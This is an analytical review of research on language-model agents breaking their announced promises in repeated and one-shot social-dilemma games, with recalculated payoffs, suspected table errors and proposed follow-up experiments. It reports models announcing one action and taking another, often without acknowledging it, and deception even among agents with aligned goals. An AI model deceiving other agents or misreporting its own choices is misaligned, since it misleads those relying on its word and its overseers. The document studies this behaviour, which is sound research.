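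Shi and colleagues argue that models that break assigned promises would probably break their own too. This is open to some doubt because an assigned promise can be plainly foolish. In Weakest Link, a model may be assigned an announced effort of 5 when another player has announced 0, and it would lose 10 by keeping its word. In the five-player version of this game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke 50% of its assigned promises and GPT-5 broke 83%. In the repeated games, where agents wrote their own announcements, Claude Opus 4.6 broke none and GPT-5.2 broke 15.3%. The comparison is loose because the models and settings differ, but it doesn't support Shi and colleagues' argument.

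More usefully, the one-shot study sorts broken promises by their effect on the model's own payoff and on the group, assuming that the other players keep their word. Suppose a model and two other fishers share a lake that collapses if they take more than 9 fish. The model has promised to take 2 and the others 4 each, for a total of 10. If the model keeps its promise, everyone gets nothing. If it takes 1 instead, the lake survives and the model earns 1, so the break is "win-win".

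A model playing a diner breaks its word selfishly if it promises to order a cheap meal and orders an expensive one, and altruistically if it does the reverse. The fourth type, sabotage, helps neither the model nor the group, as when a model goes to a bar where one more person will make it too crowded for anyone to enjoy.

When a win-win break was possible, the models made one 72.9% of the time on average, compared with 38.4% for selfish breaks, 27.7% for altruistic ones and 19.3% for sabotage. A count of all broken promises would therefore include many that did the group no harm. But the rate of selfish breaks varied widely between models. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5 always ordered the expensive meal, even when it had promised to order the cheap one.

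Meta's Llama-3.3-70B did almost the reverse. In the five-player version, it broke every promise to order expensive and only one in five promises to order cheap, so it ordered cheap in nine out of ten situations. This older model had no record of earlier rounds and no later rounds that its choice could affect, yet it still favored the cheap dish, as the Llama-4 groups did.

Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 read the short explanations that accompanied 20,428 broken promises and rate how fully each one acknowledged the break. In 54% of all cases, the explanation either omitted the announcement or mentioned it without acknowledging the change. Such cases were a majority for only four of the nine models, so the counts support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that most models break promises without any stated awareness of doing so.

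The prompts can account for much of the difference between the two studies, one of which found mostly unacknowledged breaks and the other mostly premeditated ones. In the repeated games, each agent had to state what it would do and what it would say, so any difference between the two had to appear in the plan. In the one-shot games, each model had to give only an action and a brief reason, and a model has little cause to discuss an announcement it never wrote.

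A follow-up by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, dropped such prompts. GPT-5.4 agents gathered resources in a simulated world, with goals given as a story, free conversation and no mention of deception or strategy. Deception still appeared, so it doesn't depend on a prompt that invites it. It was most common among agents whose goals were fully aligned, at 28.65% of messages, compared with 21.65% among competitors and 19.31% in groups with a mixture of goals. Aligned agents have the least to gain from misleading one another, so self-interest is unlikely to explain much of their deception.

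## Who gains and who loses when models are mixed

In the Diner's Dilemma, five Llama agents playing together earn 2.99 each. When Llama agents are grouped with GPT or Claude agents, they nearly always earn less than that, and the GPT or Claude agents earn more than they do in groups of their own model. Shi and colleagues tested every pairing of the three models in all six games, with each model as both the minority and the majority. The minority was either one agent announcing first, one agent announcing last, or two agents announcing second and fourth. The six minority-majority pairings, six games and three arrangements make the 108 mixed combinations.

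For each combination, Shi and colleagues report the minority's mean payoff over ten rounds and the payoff gap. Subtracting the gap from the minority's payoff gives the majority's. They report no standard deviations for the mixed groups, and a lone agent made only 200 decisions per combination, so small differences may be noise.

### One Llama agent at a table of four others

When one Llama agent joined four GPT agents in the Diner's Dilemma and announced first, the Llama agent earned 0.82 on average and the GPT agents earned 2.37. With four Claude agents, the Llama agent earned 0.02 on average and the Claude agents earned 2.62. GPT and Claude agents each earn 2.00 when they play with copies of themselves, so both cases meet the definition of exploitation.

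Shi and colleagues don't report how often each side ordered the expensive dish, but it can be calculated from the payoffs. The payoff gap between the two sides is 5 times the difference between their rates of ordering the expensive dish. Each expensive order takes 1 from the table's total payoff of 15, so the group's mean payoff is 3 minus the share of dishes that were expensive.

When one Llama agent played with four GPT agents, the five earned 0.82 + 4 × 2.37 = 10.30 in total, or 2.06 each on average, so 94% of the dishes were expensive. The Llama agent earned 1.55 less than the average GPT agent, so it ordered expensive 31 percentage points less often. Both facts hold only if the GPT agents ordered expensive practically every time and the Llama agent ordered expensive in 69% of rounds and cheap in the other 31%. By the same method, the Llama agent ordered cheap in 52% of rounds among Claude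 agents, who also practically always ordered expensive.

Each cheap order lowered the Llama agent's payoff by 3.8 and raised each tablemate's by 1.2. The Llama agent ordered cheap 31% of the time, so its average payoff fell from 2.00, what each agent gets when the whole table orders expensive, to 2.00 − 0.31 × 3.8 = 0.82.

Its earnings fell from 2.99 to 0.82 for two reasons. It lost 0.99 because the others ordered the expensive option, which it could have avoided only by changing their orders. It lost the other 1.18 by ordering the cheap option itself. An agent that always ordered the expensive option would have earned 2.00 in its place if the GPT agents had still ordered as they did.

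The Llama agent almost never chose the expensive order among other Llama agents, but did so 69% of the time among GPT agents and 48% of the time among Claude agents. The expensive order had the highest payoff in these mixed groups, but Llama was still far from always choosing it.

Shi and colleagues write that the gaps appeared in the first round and persisted through all ten, but the figures they offer are ten-round averages, which can't show how the gaps changed from round to round. The Llama agent ordered cheap in 31% of rounds. It could have done so now and then throughout, or in the first three rounds and never again, in which case the gap would have closed by the fourth.

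### When the lone agent speaks last

Announcing last hurt the Llama agent when it was among GPT agents. Its payoff fell from 0.82 to 0.23, and it ordered cheap in 58% of rounds, up from 31%. Among Claude agents, its payoff fell only from 0.02 to −0.10, and its share of cheap orders rose from 52% to 56%. That rise is about eight orders in 200, which could easily be chance.

Every agent hears all the announcements before it orders, so speaking last gives an agent no extra information for that choice. The speaking sequence affects only which announcements each agent has heard when it makes its own.

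The table lists every lone-agent group that includes Llama. The order rates come from the arithmetic above and may be off by about a percentage point because Shi and colleagues round their payoffs.

| Lone agent | Other four | Lone agent announces | Lone agent earns | Others earn (each) | Lone agent orders expensive | Others order expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT | First | 0.82 | 2.37 | 69% | 100% |
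| Llama | GPT | Last | 0.23 | 2.68 | 42% | 91% |
| Llama | Claude | First | 0.02 | 2.62 | 48% | 100% |
| Llama | Claude | Last | −0.10 | 2.67 | 44% | 99% |
| GPT | Llama | First | 4.15 | 2.60 | 34% | 3% |
| GPT | Llama | Last | 6.31 | 1.82 | 100% | 10% |
| Claude | Llama | First | 5.99 | 1.95 | 89% | 8% |
| Claude | Llama | Last | 5.54 | 1.98 | 88% | 17% |

Llama agents also lost when they were in the majority. When one Claude agent joined four Llama agents and announced first, each Llama agent earned 1.04 less per round than it would have in an all-Llama group. Together they lost 4.16 per round, slightly more than the 3.99 that the Claude agent gained over its own baseline. They lost because they kept ordering the cheap option in 92% of rounds.

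The oddest figure in the table is for a lone GPT agent that announced first, which ordered expensive only 34% of the time. GPT agents always ordered expensive in all-GPT groups, and by ordering cheap here the lone agent gave up a good deal of money. When it announced last, it ordered expensive almost every time and averaged 6.31, close to the maximum of 6.80. A lone Claude agent's orders hardly changed with its position.

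In their abstract on the International Conference on Machine Learning website, Shi and colleagues report payoff gaps of "up to 5.00 points". That is the largest possible gap in the Diner's Dilemma, and it requires one side to always order the expensive meal and the other to always order the cheap one. The largest gap in their table for this game is 4.49, for the lone GPT agent that announced last. The 5.00 may come from a single round or from an earlier version of the results.

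### Claude and GPT together

In mixed groups playing the Diner's Dilemma, Claude and GPT agents both earned within 0.01 of 2.00, whichever model was in the minority and whatever its speaking position. All the agents ordered the expensive meal, as both models do in groups of their own kind, so mixing them didn't change what either model earned.

Shi and colleagues report that in these groups both models mostly announced "cheap" and ordered expensive in the first round, but that by the fourth they had stopped deceiving and announced "expensive." This can't be right for their example, a group with one Claude agent among GPT agents. If deception stopped after three rounds, it could average at most 30% over ten, but their table gives 44% for Claude and 66% for GPT when the Claude agent announces first. The description better fits one GPT agent among four Claude agents, where the rates are 21%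 for GPT and 10% for Claude. The error doesn't affect the payoffs, but it means the two models settle into honest announcements in some of these groups at most.

### Large gaps in El Farol

Shi and colleagues write that the gaps in El Farol were minimal, below 0.40, but 15 of the 18 El Farol gaps in their table exceed 0.40. The largest is 8.51, nearly twice the largest in the Diner's Dilemma, so by their measure of exploitation, El Farol should have been their main example.

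The gap of 8.51 comes from a group in which one Claude agent announced after four Llama agents. The Claude agent averaged 8.55 and the Llama agents 0.04. These averages are about what each model earns in same-model groups, as was also the case when the Claude agent announced first.

A group earns 20 per round when it sends two agents to the bar, but five Llama agents earn almost none of it. In the mixed group, the payoffs suggest that the four Llama agents nearly always stayed home. If so, the lone Claude agent went in about 74% of rounds when it announced first and 86% when it announced last, and it took money that nobody else was collecting. A Llama agent would also have earned 10 by joining it while the other three stayed home, but Llama agents miss the same opportunity in all-Llama groups.

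The master's thesis *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026) compares the kinds of broken promise possible in each game, again assuming that the other players keep their word. Every broken promise that benefits the player harms the group in the Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods, but none does in El Farol. An agent that goes to the bar unannounced either finds room, which hurts nobody, or makes the bar too crowded and loses 5 itself.

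One player can still gain at another's expense in El Farol by claiming a place the other would have used. Shi's classification holds everyone else's action fixed, so it does not cover this case. The case would matter if the Llama agents wanted to go and stayed home only because of the Claude agent's announcement, but they also stayed home without the announcement.

Mixing models can even help both sides in this game, since copies of one model reason alike and may all go to the bar at once. Five GPT agents average a payoff of −0.88, and five Claude agents average 0.71. When one Claude agent joined four GPT agents and announced first, it averaged 4.35 and they averaged 0.69. Both models therefore earned more than they do in single-model groups, although the gap between them, 3.66, is larger than the gap between one Llama agent and four Claude agents in the Diner's Dilemma.

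When the Claude agent announced last, it averaged 0.90 and the GPT agents −1.21, which is 0.33 below their baseline. Strictly, that meets the definition of exploitation, but the drop is small in a game where a single decision can earn 10 or −5. With one Llama agent among four Claude agents, both models earned less than in groups of only their own model. When the Llama agent announced first, it averaged −0.35, which was still 1.22 more than the Claude agents' average of −1.57.

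### The remaining four games

Payoff gaps also aren't directly comparable across games, because the largest possible gap varies. The next table shows one combination from each game, always with the lone agent announcing first. It lists the payoff gap and each side's change from its same-model baseline.

| Game | Lone agent and other four | Gap | Lone agent's change | Others' change (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
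| Diner's Dilemma | Llama, Claude | −2.60 | −2.97 | +0.62 |
| El Farol | Claude, Llama | +7.36 | +6.69 | +0.03 |
| Tragedy of the Commons | GPT, Llama | +0.76 | +1.65 | −0.04 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Llama, Claude | −0.62 | −0.33 | +1.30 |
| Public Goods | Claude, GPT | +0.02 | −0.57 | −0.15 |
| Weakest Link | Claude, GPT | −0.08 | −3.55 | +0.91 |

Shi and colleagues leave the Tragedy of the Commons out of their comparison of the games, although the gap between models' average catches reaches 1.85 fish. This largest gap occurred when one GPT agent played with four Llama agents and announced last. The GPT agent averaged 3.83 fish, while each Llama agent averaged 1.98. Much as in El Farol, the GPT agent mostly took what the others had left. Five Llama agents catch about 10 fish in total from a lake that can supply 15, so a newcomer can take more than its share without causing a collapse. Each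 Llama agent caught only 0.07 fewer fish than it does in an all-Llama group.

A lone Llama agent in that game did lose. Among four Claude agents, it averaged 1.43 when it announced first, down from 2.05, while the Claude agents averaged 2.10, up from 1.15. Groups of Claude agents often overfish the lake and get nothing. The Llama agent's modest catches probably make a collapse less likely, which would benefit the Claude agents. But the Llama agent would also get nothing when the lake does collapse, which never happened among other Llama agents.

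In the Volunteer's Dilemma, if at least one agent volunteers, those who don't earn 1 more than those who do. If nobody volunteers, everyone loses 5. The gap therefore equals the majority's rate of volunteering minus the minority's, and it can't exceed 1. Shi and colleagues count this game among those with gaps below 0.40, but 14 of its 18 gaps are larger, up to 0.62. In the largest, a lone Llama agent volunteered 62 percentage points more often than the four Claude agents around it.

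Eight of the groups combined Llama with another model and had only one agent from one of the two. Llama agents volunteered more in all eight, by 46 to 62 percentage points. This did not always lower their scores. When one Claude agent joined four Llama agents and announced first, the Llama agents averaged −0.33, close to their baseline of −0.38, and the Claude agent averaged 0.18, compared with −1.39 in an all-Claude group. A lone Llama agent among Claude agents averaged −0.71, which is below the Llama baseline.

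Shi and colleagues report small gaps in Public Goods, where the two sides' gifts differed by at most 0.45 tokens out of five. But Claude agents earned less than their baseline of 5.59 in all 12 combinations that included them. In a group of five Claude agents, each gives about 1.2 tokens on average. When one Claude agent joined four GPT agents and announced first, the group's average gift was about 0.01 tokens. The Claude agent earned 5.02 and the GPT agents 5.00, so neither side took advantage of the other. The Claude agent earned less than it would have in an all-Claude group because the mixed group gave almost nothing.

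Claude agents had even more to lose in Weakest Link, where they earn the full 5.00 when they play only with each other. A lone Claude agent among four GPT agents averaged 1.45 when it announced first and 0.78 when it announced last. The GPT agents averaged 1.53 and 0.79, a little above their baseline of 0.62. The Claude agent therefore lost most of its payoff but earned only 0.08 and 0.01 less than the GPT agents.

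A model that loses relative to its baseline is usually one that cooperates well with copies of itself, as Llama does in the Diner's Dilemma and Claude does in Weakest Link. GPT doesn't cooperate well with copies of itself in either game, so it has little to lose there from being mixed with other models.

### A result that may have the wrong labels

In the Diner's Dilemma, four kinds of group split two to three between Llama and another model, and three of them followed the same pattern as the lone-agent groups. With two Llama agents and three Claude agents, the Llama agents averaged 0.64 and the Claude agents 3.34. With two GPT agents and three Llama agents, the GPT agents averaged 5.12 and the Llama agents 0.79. With two Claude agents and three Llama agents, the Claude agents averaged 4.33 and the Llama agents 1.24.

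But when two Llama agents were mixed with three GPT agents, the Llama agents averaged 4.38 and the GPT agents 1.53. The gap favours Llama, and each side's change from its baseline is the reverse of what happened everywhere else. Shi and colleagues don't mention this result when they write that Llama is "systematically exploited".

If the figures are right, the GPT agents ordered the cheap option about 90% of the time when two Llama agents were at the table, while the Llama agents ordered the expensive option in 67% of rounds. With only one Llama agent at the table, the GPT agents ordered the expensive option at least 91% of the time. It is hard to see why a second Llama agent would lead them to give up so much, especially since the Llama agents mostly ordered the expensive option.

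A mistake in the table would be a simpler explanation. Shi and colleagues may have swapped the names of the models. In that case, two GPT agents ordered the expensive dish in 67% of rounds and three Llama agents in 10%, which is much closer to how both models behave elsewhere. However, the table already has a row for two GPT agents among three Llama agents, in which the GPT agents ordered the expensive dish almost every time. The table would then have two different results for the same set-up and none for two Llama agents among three GPT agents. Shi and colleagues can't have swapped only the two payoffs, because the five diners would then have averaged 3.24, and no group can average more than 3.00.

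The El Farol results are similarly puzzling. Two Llama agents among three Claude agents averaged 6.95, and the Claude agents averaged −0.04. For two Claude agents among three Llama agents, the figures are almost identical, at 7.00 and 0.02. A lone Llama agent among four Claude agents earned slightly less than zero, so it would be surprising if two Llama agents earned an average of about 7 among three Claude agents.

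The published deception rates also suggest that some labels are wrong, because the model with the higher rate changes when there are two GPT agents instead of one. In El Farol, the rates were 41% to 44% for one GPT agent and 98% for the four Llama agents playing with it. With two GPT agents, they were 93% for GPT and 43% for Llama. In the Tragedy of the Commons, the rate for a lone GPT agent was 62% or 95%, depending on when it announced, and the rate for the Llama agents was 15% to 18%. With two GPT agents, the rates were 16% for GPT and 92% for Llama.

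In both rows, the minority and the majority appear to be swapped, but other rows with two minority agents look normal, so no single correction fixes the table. The deception rates, 71% for Llama and 79% for GPT, don't help with the disputed Diner's Dilemma group either, because either model could plausibly have produced either figure.

A labelling mistake seems more likely than a real reversal, but the published tables don't contain enough information to tell. Shi and colleagues have released their code, and their 126 combinations cost an average of about $13 each, so anyone with access to the same models could rerun the disputed group to check.

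## Whether different readings of messages explain the payoff gap

Shi and colleagues think Llama agents lose in the Diner's Dilemma because they read announcements differently from GPT and Claude agents. On this account, a Llama agent treats an announcement as a commitment, so it orders the cheap meal when the others announce "cheap". GPT and Claude agents treat announcements as non-binding and order the expensive meal whatever the Llama agent has announced, so the Llama agent helps pay for their better meals.

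Believing a message doesn't lower a diner's payoff unless it changes what the diner orders, so the explanation also works only if Llama agents are conditional cooperators, meaning they order the cheap dish when they expect others to. If they are, a Llama agent should order the cheap dish more often after hearing "cheap" than after hearing "expensive", and it should lose most to agents that announce "cheap" and then order the expensive dish.

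### Evidence for the explanation

Shi and colleagues say the gaps were there from the first round, which would mean they didn't come from anything the agents learned during play. Their ten-round averages can't confirm that the gaps began that early, but it is plausible because, in the first round of same-model games, Llama agents ordered cheap 96% of the time, while GPT and Claude agents never did. However, an early gap would also appear if Llama agents ordered cheap out of habit and ignored announcements.

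The Llama agent also lost more when it announced last among GPT agents. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that a trusting reader does worse the more it hears, but speaking last gives the agent no extra information when it orders. The difference is in its own announcement, which it now writes after reading the other four and sees again when it orders. The agent may be promising "cheap" because the other four did, and then keeping that promise.

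The study's most direct evidence is the compliance rate, how often an agent's order matches what another agent announced. When a lone Llama agent announced first among GPT agents, its orders matched the GPT agents' announcements 52% of the time, and the GPT agents' orders matched the Llama agent's announcement 43% of the time. When the Llama agent announced last, the rates were 59% and 35%.

The published figures contain better evidence for the explanation than this. The GPT agents practically always ordered expensive when the Llama agent announced first, so their false announcements, 79% of all their announcements, must have been "cheap". The Llama agent ordered cheap in 31% of rounds, and its orders matched 52% of the GPT agents' announcements. This is possible only if practically all its cheap orders followed "cheap" announcements (31% matching "cheap" plus 21% matching "expensive"). So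 the Llama agent ordered cheap about 39% of the time after "cheap" and almost never after "expensive".

Shi and colleagues' explanation predicts this pattern, although the Llama agent still ordered expensive most of the time after hearing "cheap". The announcements may not have caused the orders. If the GPT agents announced "cheap" mostly in early rounds, and the Llama agent also ordered cheap mostly in early rounds, the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

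### Matching without following

A compliance rate measures how often an agent's action matches an announcement, whether or not the announcement influenced the action. In a game with two actions, an agent that tossed a coin would match 50% of announcements on average. The GPT agents that matched the Llama agent's announcements 43% of the time ordered expensive in every round, so 43% is how often the Llama agent announced "expensive".

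The table gives the rates for all the Diner's Dilemma groups in which one agent joined four of another model and either the single agent or the four were Llama.

| Lone agent and other four | Lone agent announces | Llama matches the other model | The other model matches Llama | Llama's payoff minus the other model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GPT | First | 52% | 43% | −1.55 |
| Llama, GPT | Last | 59% | 35% | −2.45 |
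| Llama, Claude | First | 55% | 80% | −2.60 |
| Llama, Claude | Last | 54% | 71% | −2.77 |
| GPT, Llama | First | 43% | 29% | −1.55 |
| GPT, Llama | Last | 55% | 92% | −4.49 |
| Claude, Llama | First | 53% | 83% | −4.04 |
| Claude, Llama | Last | 23% | 88% | −3.56 |

Llama had the lower payoff in all eight groups, but it had the higher compliance rate in only three, all of which paired it with GPT. If a high compliance rate meant that an agent treated announcements as binding, Claude would count as trusting and Llama as cynical.

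The compliance measure is even more misleading in El Farol. When a lone Claude agent joined four Llama agents, its compliance rate was 74% if it announced first and 86% if it announced last. It went to the bar in the same percentages of rounds. The Llama agents kept announcing that they would go, so the measure counted the Claude agent as complying whenever it went too. But an agent that believed four others were going would have stayed home, so the Claude agent earned its high payoffs by acting as if the announcements were false.

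A high compliance rate is easier to interpret in Weakest Link, where the best response is to match the lowest announced effort. A lone Claude agent among GPT agents matched their announcements 91% of the time when it announced first, while they matched its announcement only 39% of the time. Claude acted as if it took the GPT agents at their word, so even if one accepts compliance as a sign of trust, Claude doesn't treat announcements as cheap talk in every game.

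### Losing to agents that tell the truth

The Claude results are a more serious problem for the explanation. When a lone Llama agent announced first, the four Claude agents made false announcements only 14% of the time, compared with 79% for GPT agents. Yet the Llama agent earned less among Claude agents (0.02) than among GPT agents (0.82).

The Claude agents also practically always ordered expensive, so they announced "cheap" 14% of the time and "expensive" 86% of the time. The Llama agent ordered cheap in 52% of rounds. Even if every "cheap" from a Claude agent had coincided with a cheap order, most of those orders would still have come when the typical Claude agent had announced "expensive". Combining these figures with the compliance rates gives an estimate of how the Llama agent responded to each announcement:

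| Announcement the Llama agent heard | How often GPT agents made it | Llama then ordered cheap | How often Claude agents made it | Llama then ordered cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cheap" | 79% | 39% | 14% | 75% |
| "Expensive" | 21% | 0% | 86% | 48% |

These estimates may be off by several points because the published rates are rounded and pool four agents, but the difference between GPT and Claude is much larger than that. If the Llama agent had ordered cheap no more often after "cheap" messages than after "expensive" ones, its share of cheap orders would have dropped from 31% to zero among GPT agents, but only from 52% to 48% among Claude agents. Misplaced trust could therefore account for all of its cheap orders among GPT agents but hardly any among Claude agents, where it lost more.

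Llama agents also earned less than a mostly honest Claude agent when they were the majority. A lone Claude agent that announced last ordered the expensive option 88% of the time and made false announcements 15% of the time, so it announced "expensive" and ordered it in at least 73% of rounds. The Llama agents still ordered the cheap option 83% of the time. The Claude agent's average payoff was 5.54, and each Llama agent's was 1.98.

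The trust scores don't fit the explanation well either. In both the early and late rounds, a lone Llama agent gave the GPT agents average scores between 1.2 and 1.8 out of 5, where 2 means "probably untrustworthy". An agent that rates the others this low may still go along with their announcements, but it is unlikely to do so because it considers them binding.

In all-Llama groups, the agents announce "expensive" but order cheap, so each agent's orders match only about 2% of the others' announcements. If Llama treated "expensive" as a commitment and adjusted to it, these groups would order expensive.

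| Tablemates of a Llama agent | They announce "cheap" | They order cheap | The Llama agent orders cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Llama | 1–2% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Four Claude | 14% | About 0% | 52% |
| Four GPT | 79% | About 0% | 31% |

Across the three groups, Llama agents ordered cheap less often where they received more "cheap" announcements. The groups differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that the announcements made Llama agents less likely to order cheap. But if the announcements were the main reason for Llama's cheap orders, Llama agents should have ordered cheap more often in the groups where they received more of them.

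### Habit, reciprocity or ability

A simpler possibility is that Llama orders the cheap dish by default. In all-Llama groups, it did so from the first round, when the agents had no experience of each other and nearly all had announced "expensive". Part of this pattern carried over to mixed groups. When a lone Llama agent spoke first in a group of Claude agents, it announced "expensive" in about 80% of rounds and ordered the cheap dish in 52%, so it did both in at least about 32%. The older Llama-3.3-70B also favored the cheap dish in the same team's one-shot study.

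A default alone can't explain why Llama ordered cheap less often in mixed groups. Conditional cooperation might, if Llama agents respond more to what the others order than to what they announce. They would then keep ordering cheap when they see each other do so, and order cheap less often when they see GPT or Claude agents order expensive. But an agent that strictly followed this rule would stop ordering cheap after a round or two, so only 10% or 20% of its orders would be cheap, well below Llama's 31% and 52%.

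The trust scores that agents record may have made Llama slower to stop ordering cheap, especially among Claude agents. The scores reward keeping one's word, so a Claude agent that announces "expensive" and orders it can earn a high score without ever cooperating. Llama's average trust in Claude agents rose from about 2 in the first five rounds to above 3 in the last five. If Llama then took its own high scores to mean that the Claude agents would cooperate, it would keep ordering cheap for them. This is speculative, but it would explain why Llama lost more to the honest model. Neither a fixed default nor misplaced trust in announcements explains that.

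The third possibility is that Llama-4-Maverick is a weaker model and doesn't work out which dish has the higher payoff. Meta released it in the spring of 2025, well before the other two models. Shi and colleagues paid $0.60 for an amount of output text that cost $14 with GPT-5.2 and $25 with Claude Opus 4.6. Price is only a rough guide to ability, but the difference is large. GPT and Claude had no payoff gap between them in the Diner's Dilemma, even though they come from different vendors.

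Ability can't explain every gap, because GPT and Claude differed by up to 3.66 in El Farol. It also doesn't explain why a model that fails to find the best dish would pick the cheap one more than 99% of the time. But the experiment used only one model per vendor, so its results can't separate differences between vendors from differences in model ability or age.

Of these explanations, the one that seems to fit the most results is that Llama orders the cheap option by default, but does so less often when others order the expensive one. This explains the results in all-Llama groups and Llama's losses to honest Claude agents, which the commitment explanation does not. Trust in announcements may still add to Llama's losses among GPT agents, where its orders do follow the announcements it heard.

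### How readily models change their answers

The evidence is more favourable to Shi and colleagues on the separate question of whether models differ as readers at all. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) from Google, Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI. Each model judged whether a text was positive or negative, whether it was sarcastic, or whether the answer to a factual question was yes. When two models disagreed, one read the other's answer and explanation and then answered again.

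Laustsen and colleagues repeated each step ten times to measure how far a model's answers shifted. If a model first calls a text sarcastic in all ten tries, but in only four after reading another model's argument, the influence score for that text is 0.6. A score of 0 means no shift, and a score of 1 means the model always changed its answer. Most pairs of models scored above 0.5.

The scores depended more on the reader than on the writer. Average susceptibility, or how much a model is influenced as a reader, had a standard deviation of 0.19 across models and tasks, compared with 0.10 for persuasiveness, or how much a model influences others as a writer. Google's Gemma-27b was the most susceptible of the large models, with average scores between 0.78 and 0.89, although it had been very consistent in its own answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b averaged only 0.28 on sarcasm.

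Meta's and OpenAI's models showed the asymmetry that Shi and colleagues describe. On sarcasm, Llama-70b moved by 0.58 after reading gpt-oss-20b, which moved by only 0.11 after reading Llama. But when Laustsen and colleagues swapped the two models' answers and explanations in the prompt, so that each model saw the other's work as its own and vice versa, those figures became 0.43 and 0.39. Much of the asymmetry therefore came from gpt-oss-20b writing more persuasive explanations, and less from Llama being a more trusting reader.

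A small change in the prompt can also greatly change how much one model influences another. Alibaba's Qwen-72b moved by only 0.13 after reading Llama-70b's output, and often became surer of its original answer. When Laustsen and colleagues removed Qwen's own earlier answer from the prompt, that figure rose to 0.76. Llama-70b's figure after reading Qwen's output was 0.53 with or without its own earlier answer. In Shi and colleagues' games, every agent sees its own plan just before it acts, which might make some models stick to their plans much more than others. If so, a different prompt could change which models seem to trust announcements.

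Llama-70b was 13% to 27% more susceptible to other models than to copies of itself, while gpt-oss-20b was less susceptible to other models than to its own copies. So how a model reads messages from its own copies doesn't reliably predict how it will read messages from another vendor's model. The comparison is slightly uneven, because two copies of a model can disagree only on texts where that model gives mixed answers, and those texts are probably harder.

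Model size, which often correlates with ability, was a poor predictor of influence. In mixed pairs from the Gemma and Llama families, the smaller model influenced the larger one at least as much as the larger influenced it. This makes it less likely that weaker models are generally more gullible, but it is little evidence of whether they can find the best action in a game.

These results concern opinions about a text, where the other model has no reason to mislead. Changing an answer after reading a good argument is sensible, and it improved accuracy on the sarcasm task. An announcement about a future order contains no argument to check, and its sender may profit from being believed. A model that is open to persuasion about sarcasm could therefore still ignore what another model says it will order for dinner. Laustsen and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to large commercial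 models.

### What developers want models to do with other agents' messages

Developers publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and differences between these documents might lead models to read the same message differently. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. The spec's core is a "chain of command", which OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a framework for deciding which instructions apply. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the bounds set by both.

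Another company's agent has no rank of its own in that chain of command. The first version of the Model Spec, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, required models to treat instructions in quoted text, attached files and tool outputs as information, not orders. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi compares the October 2026 revision with the previous version and finds the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. The revision lists manipulation by third parties among the main risks.

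Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for Claude. *Claude's new constitution* names three "principals" whom Claude serves: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. Other companies' agents aren't on that list either. The two developers therefore have similar rules about who may give orders. A supplier's agent doesn't gain authority over a buyer's agent running on either developer's model by writing "accept this price".

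However, "I will order cheap" is an announcement, not an instruction. An agent can refuse all instructions from strangers and still believe their announcements, or take them into account without believing them. A reader in Shi and colleagues' games has to judge how likely the sender is to follow through, which rules about authority don't cover.

The documents are also an uncertain guide to what models do. The revised Model Spec lists honesty and transparency as one of its five values, and Infobae reports that, according to OpenAI, the earlier text already contained these principles. GPT-5.2 still broke 97% of its announcements in all-GPT groups of diners. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully reflect the revised document, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026)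 says that its content directly shapes Claude's behavior, but all the Claude agents broke their word in the first round of the same game.

Shi and colleagues didn't test whether either document affects how a model plays. A difference between how GPT and Claude play wouldn't show that the documents caused it, because the models also differ in many other ways. A developer could test this by training copies of one model on different rules for treating other agents' messages and having the copies play the same games.

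### Experiments that would separate the explanations

All of Shi and colleagues' groups exchanged announcements, so the size of the gap without them is unknown. The next step is to run the same mixed groups without the announcement stage. Most of the gap should disappear if Llama agents lose because they trust announcements, but it should remain if they order the cheap option by default. Lorè and colleagues found that messages made small models more cooperative even where theory predicts no effect, so GPT and Claude agents' choices would also need to be compared with and without announcements.

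A better test would replace the other four diners with a script that announces "cheap" or "expensive" at random. Any difference in the Llama agent's orders would then have to come from the announcements. Using only first rounds would prevent earlier rounds from influencing its orders. Five hundred first rounds with each announcement would measure the difference to within about 6 percentage points. At the prices and message lengths that Shi and colleagues list, a thousand such rounds would cost less than a dollar for Llama and about $40 for all three models together.

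In later rounds, the script could also vary what the four diners order independently of what they announce. An agent that trusts announcements should respond to what the diners say, while one that reciprocates should respond to their previous orders. Scoring each tablemate separately for honesty and cooperation would show whether Llama confuses the two.

The experimenter could also ask each agent, just before it orders, how many of the other four it expects to order cheap. If Llama expects four cheap orders and GPT expects none after the same announcements, they read the words differently. If both expect none and Llama orders cheap anyway, the difference is in how Llama acts on its expectations. The question might change the orders, so only half of the agents should get it.

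Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether the mismatch persists when the prompt explains what an announcement means. The prompt could state either that announcements don't bind anyone and agents often break them, or that software forces every agent to act as it announced. A Llama agent that had mistaken announcements for commitments should stop ordering cheap under the first version. A conditional cooperator might stop too, so this test works best alongside the question about expectations.

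To test whether an agent can do the arithmetic, the experimenter could add a sentence to the rules saying that the expensive dish earns it 3.8 more whatever the others order. An agent that had failed to work this out should switch, while one that prefers the cheap dish for other reasons should keep ordering it. Replacing "cheap" and "expensive" with neutral labels would show whether Llama's habit depends on those words.

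| Change to the experiment | If Llama trusts announcements | If Llama orders cheap by default | If Llama reciprocates past orders | If Llama misses the better dish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No announcements | Gap mostly disappears | Gap stays | Gap shrinks over the rounds | Gap stays |
| Random announcements, first round only | More cheap orders after "cheap" | No difference | No difference | No difference |
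| Prompt says announcements don't bind | Gap shrinks | Gap stays | Little change | Gap stays |
| Prompt says expensive earns 3.8 more | Little change | Little change | Little change | Gap disappears |

Several of these causes may operate together. If so, the sizes of the changes would matter more than whether there are any.

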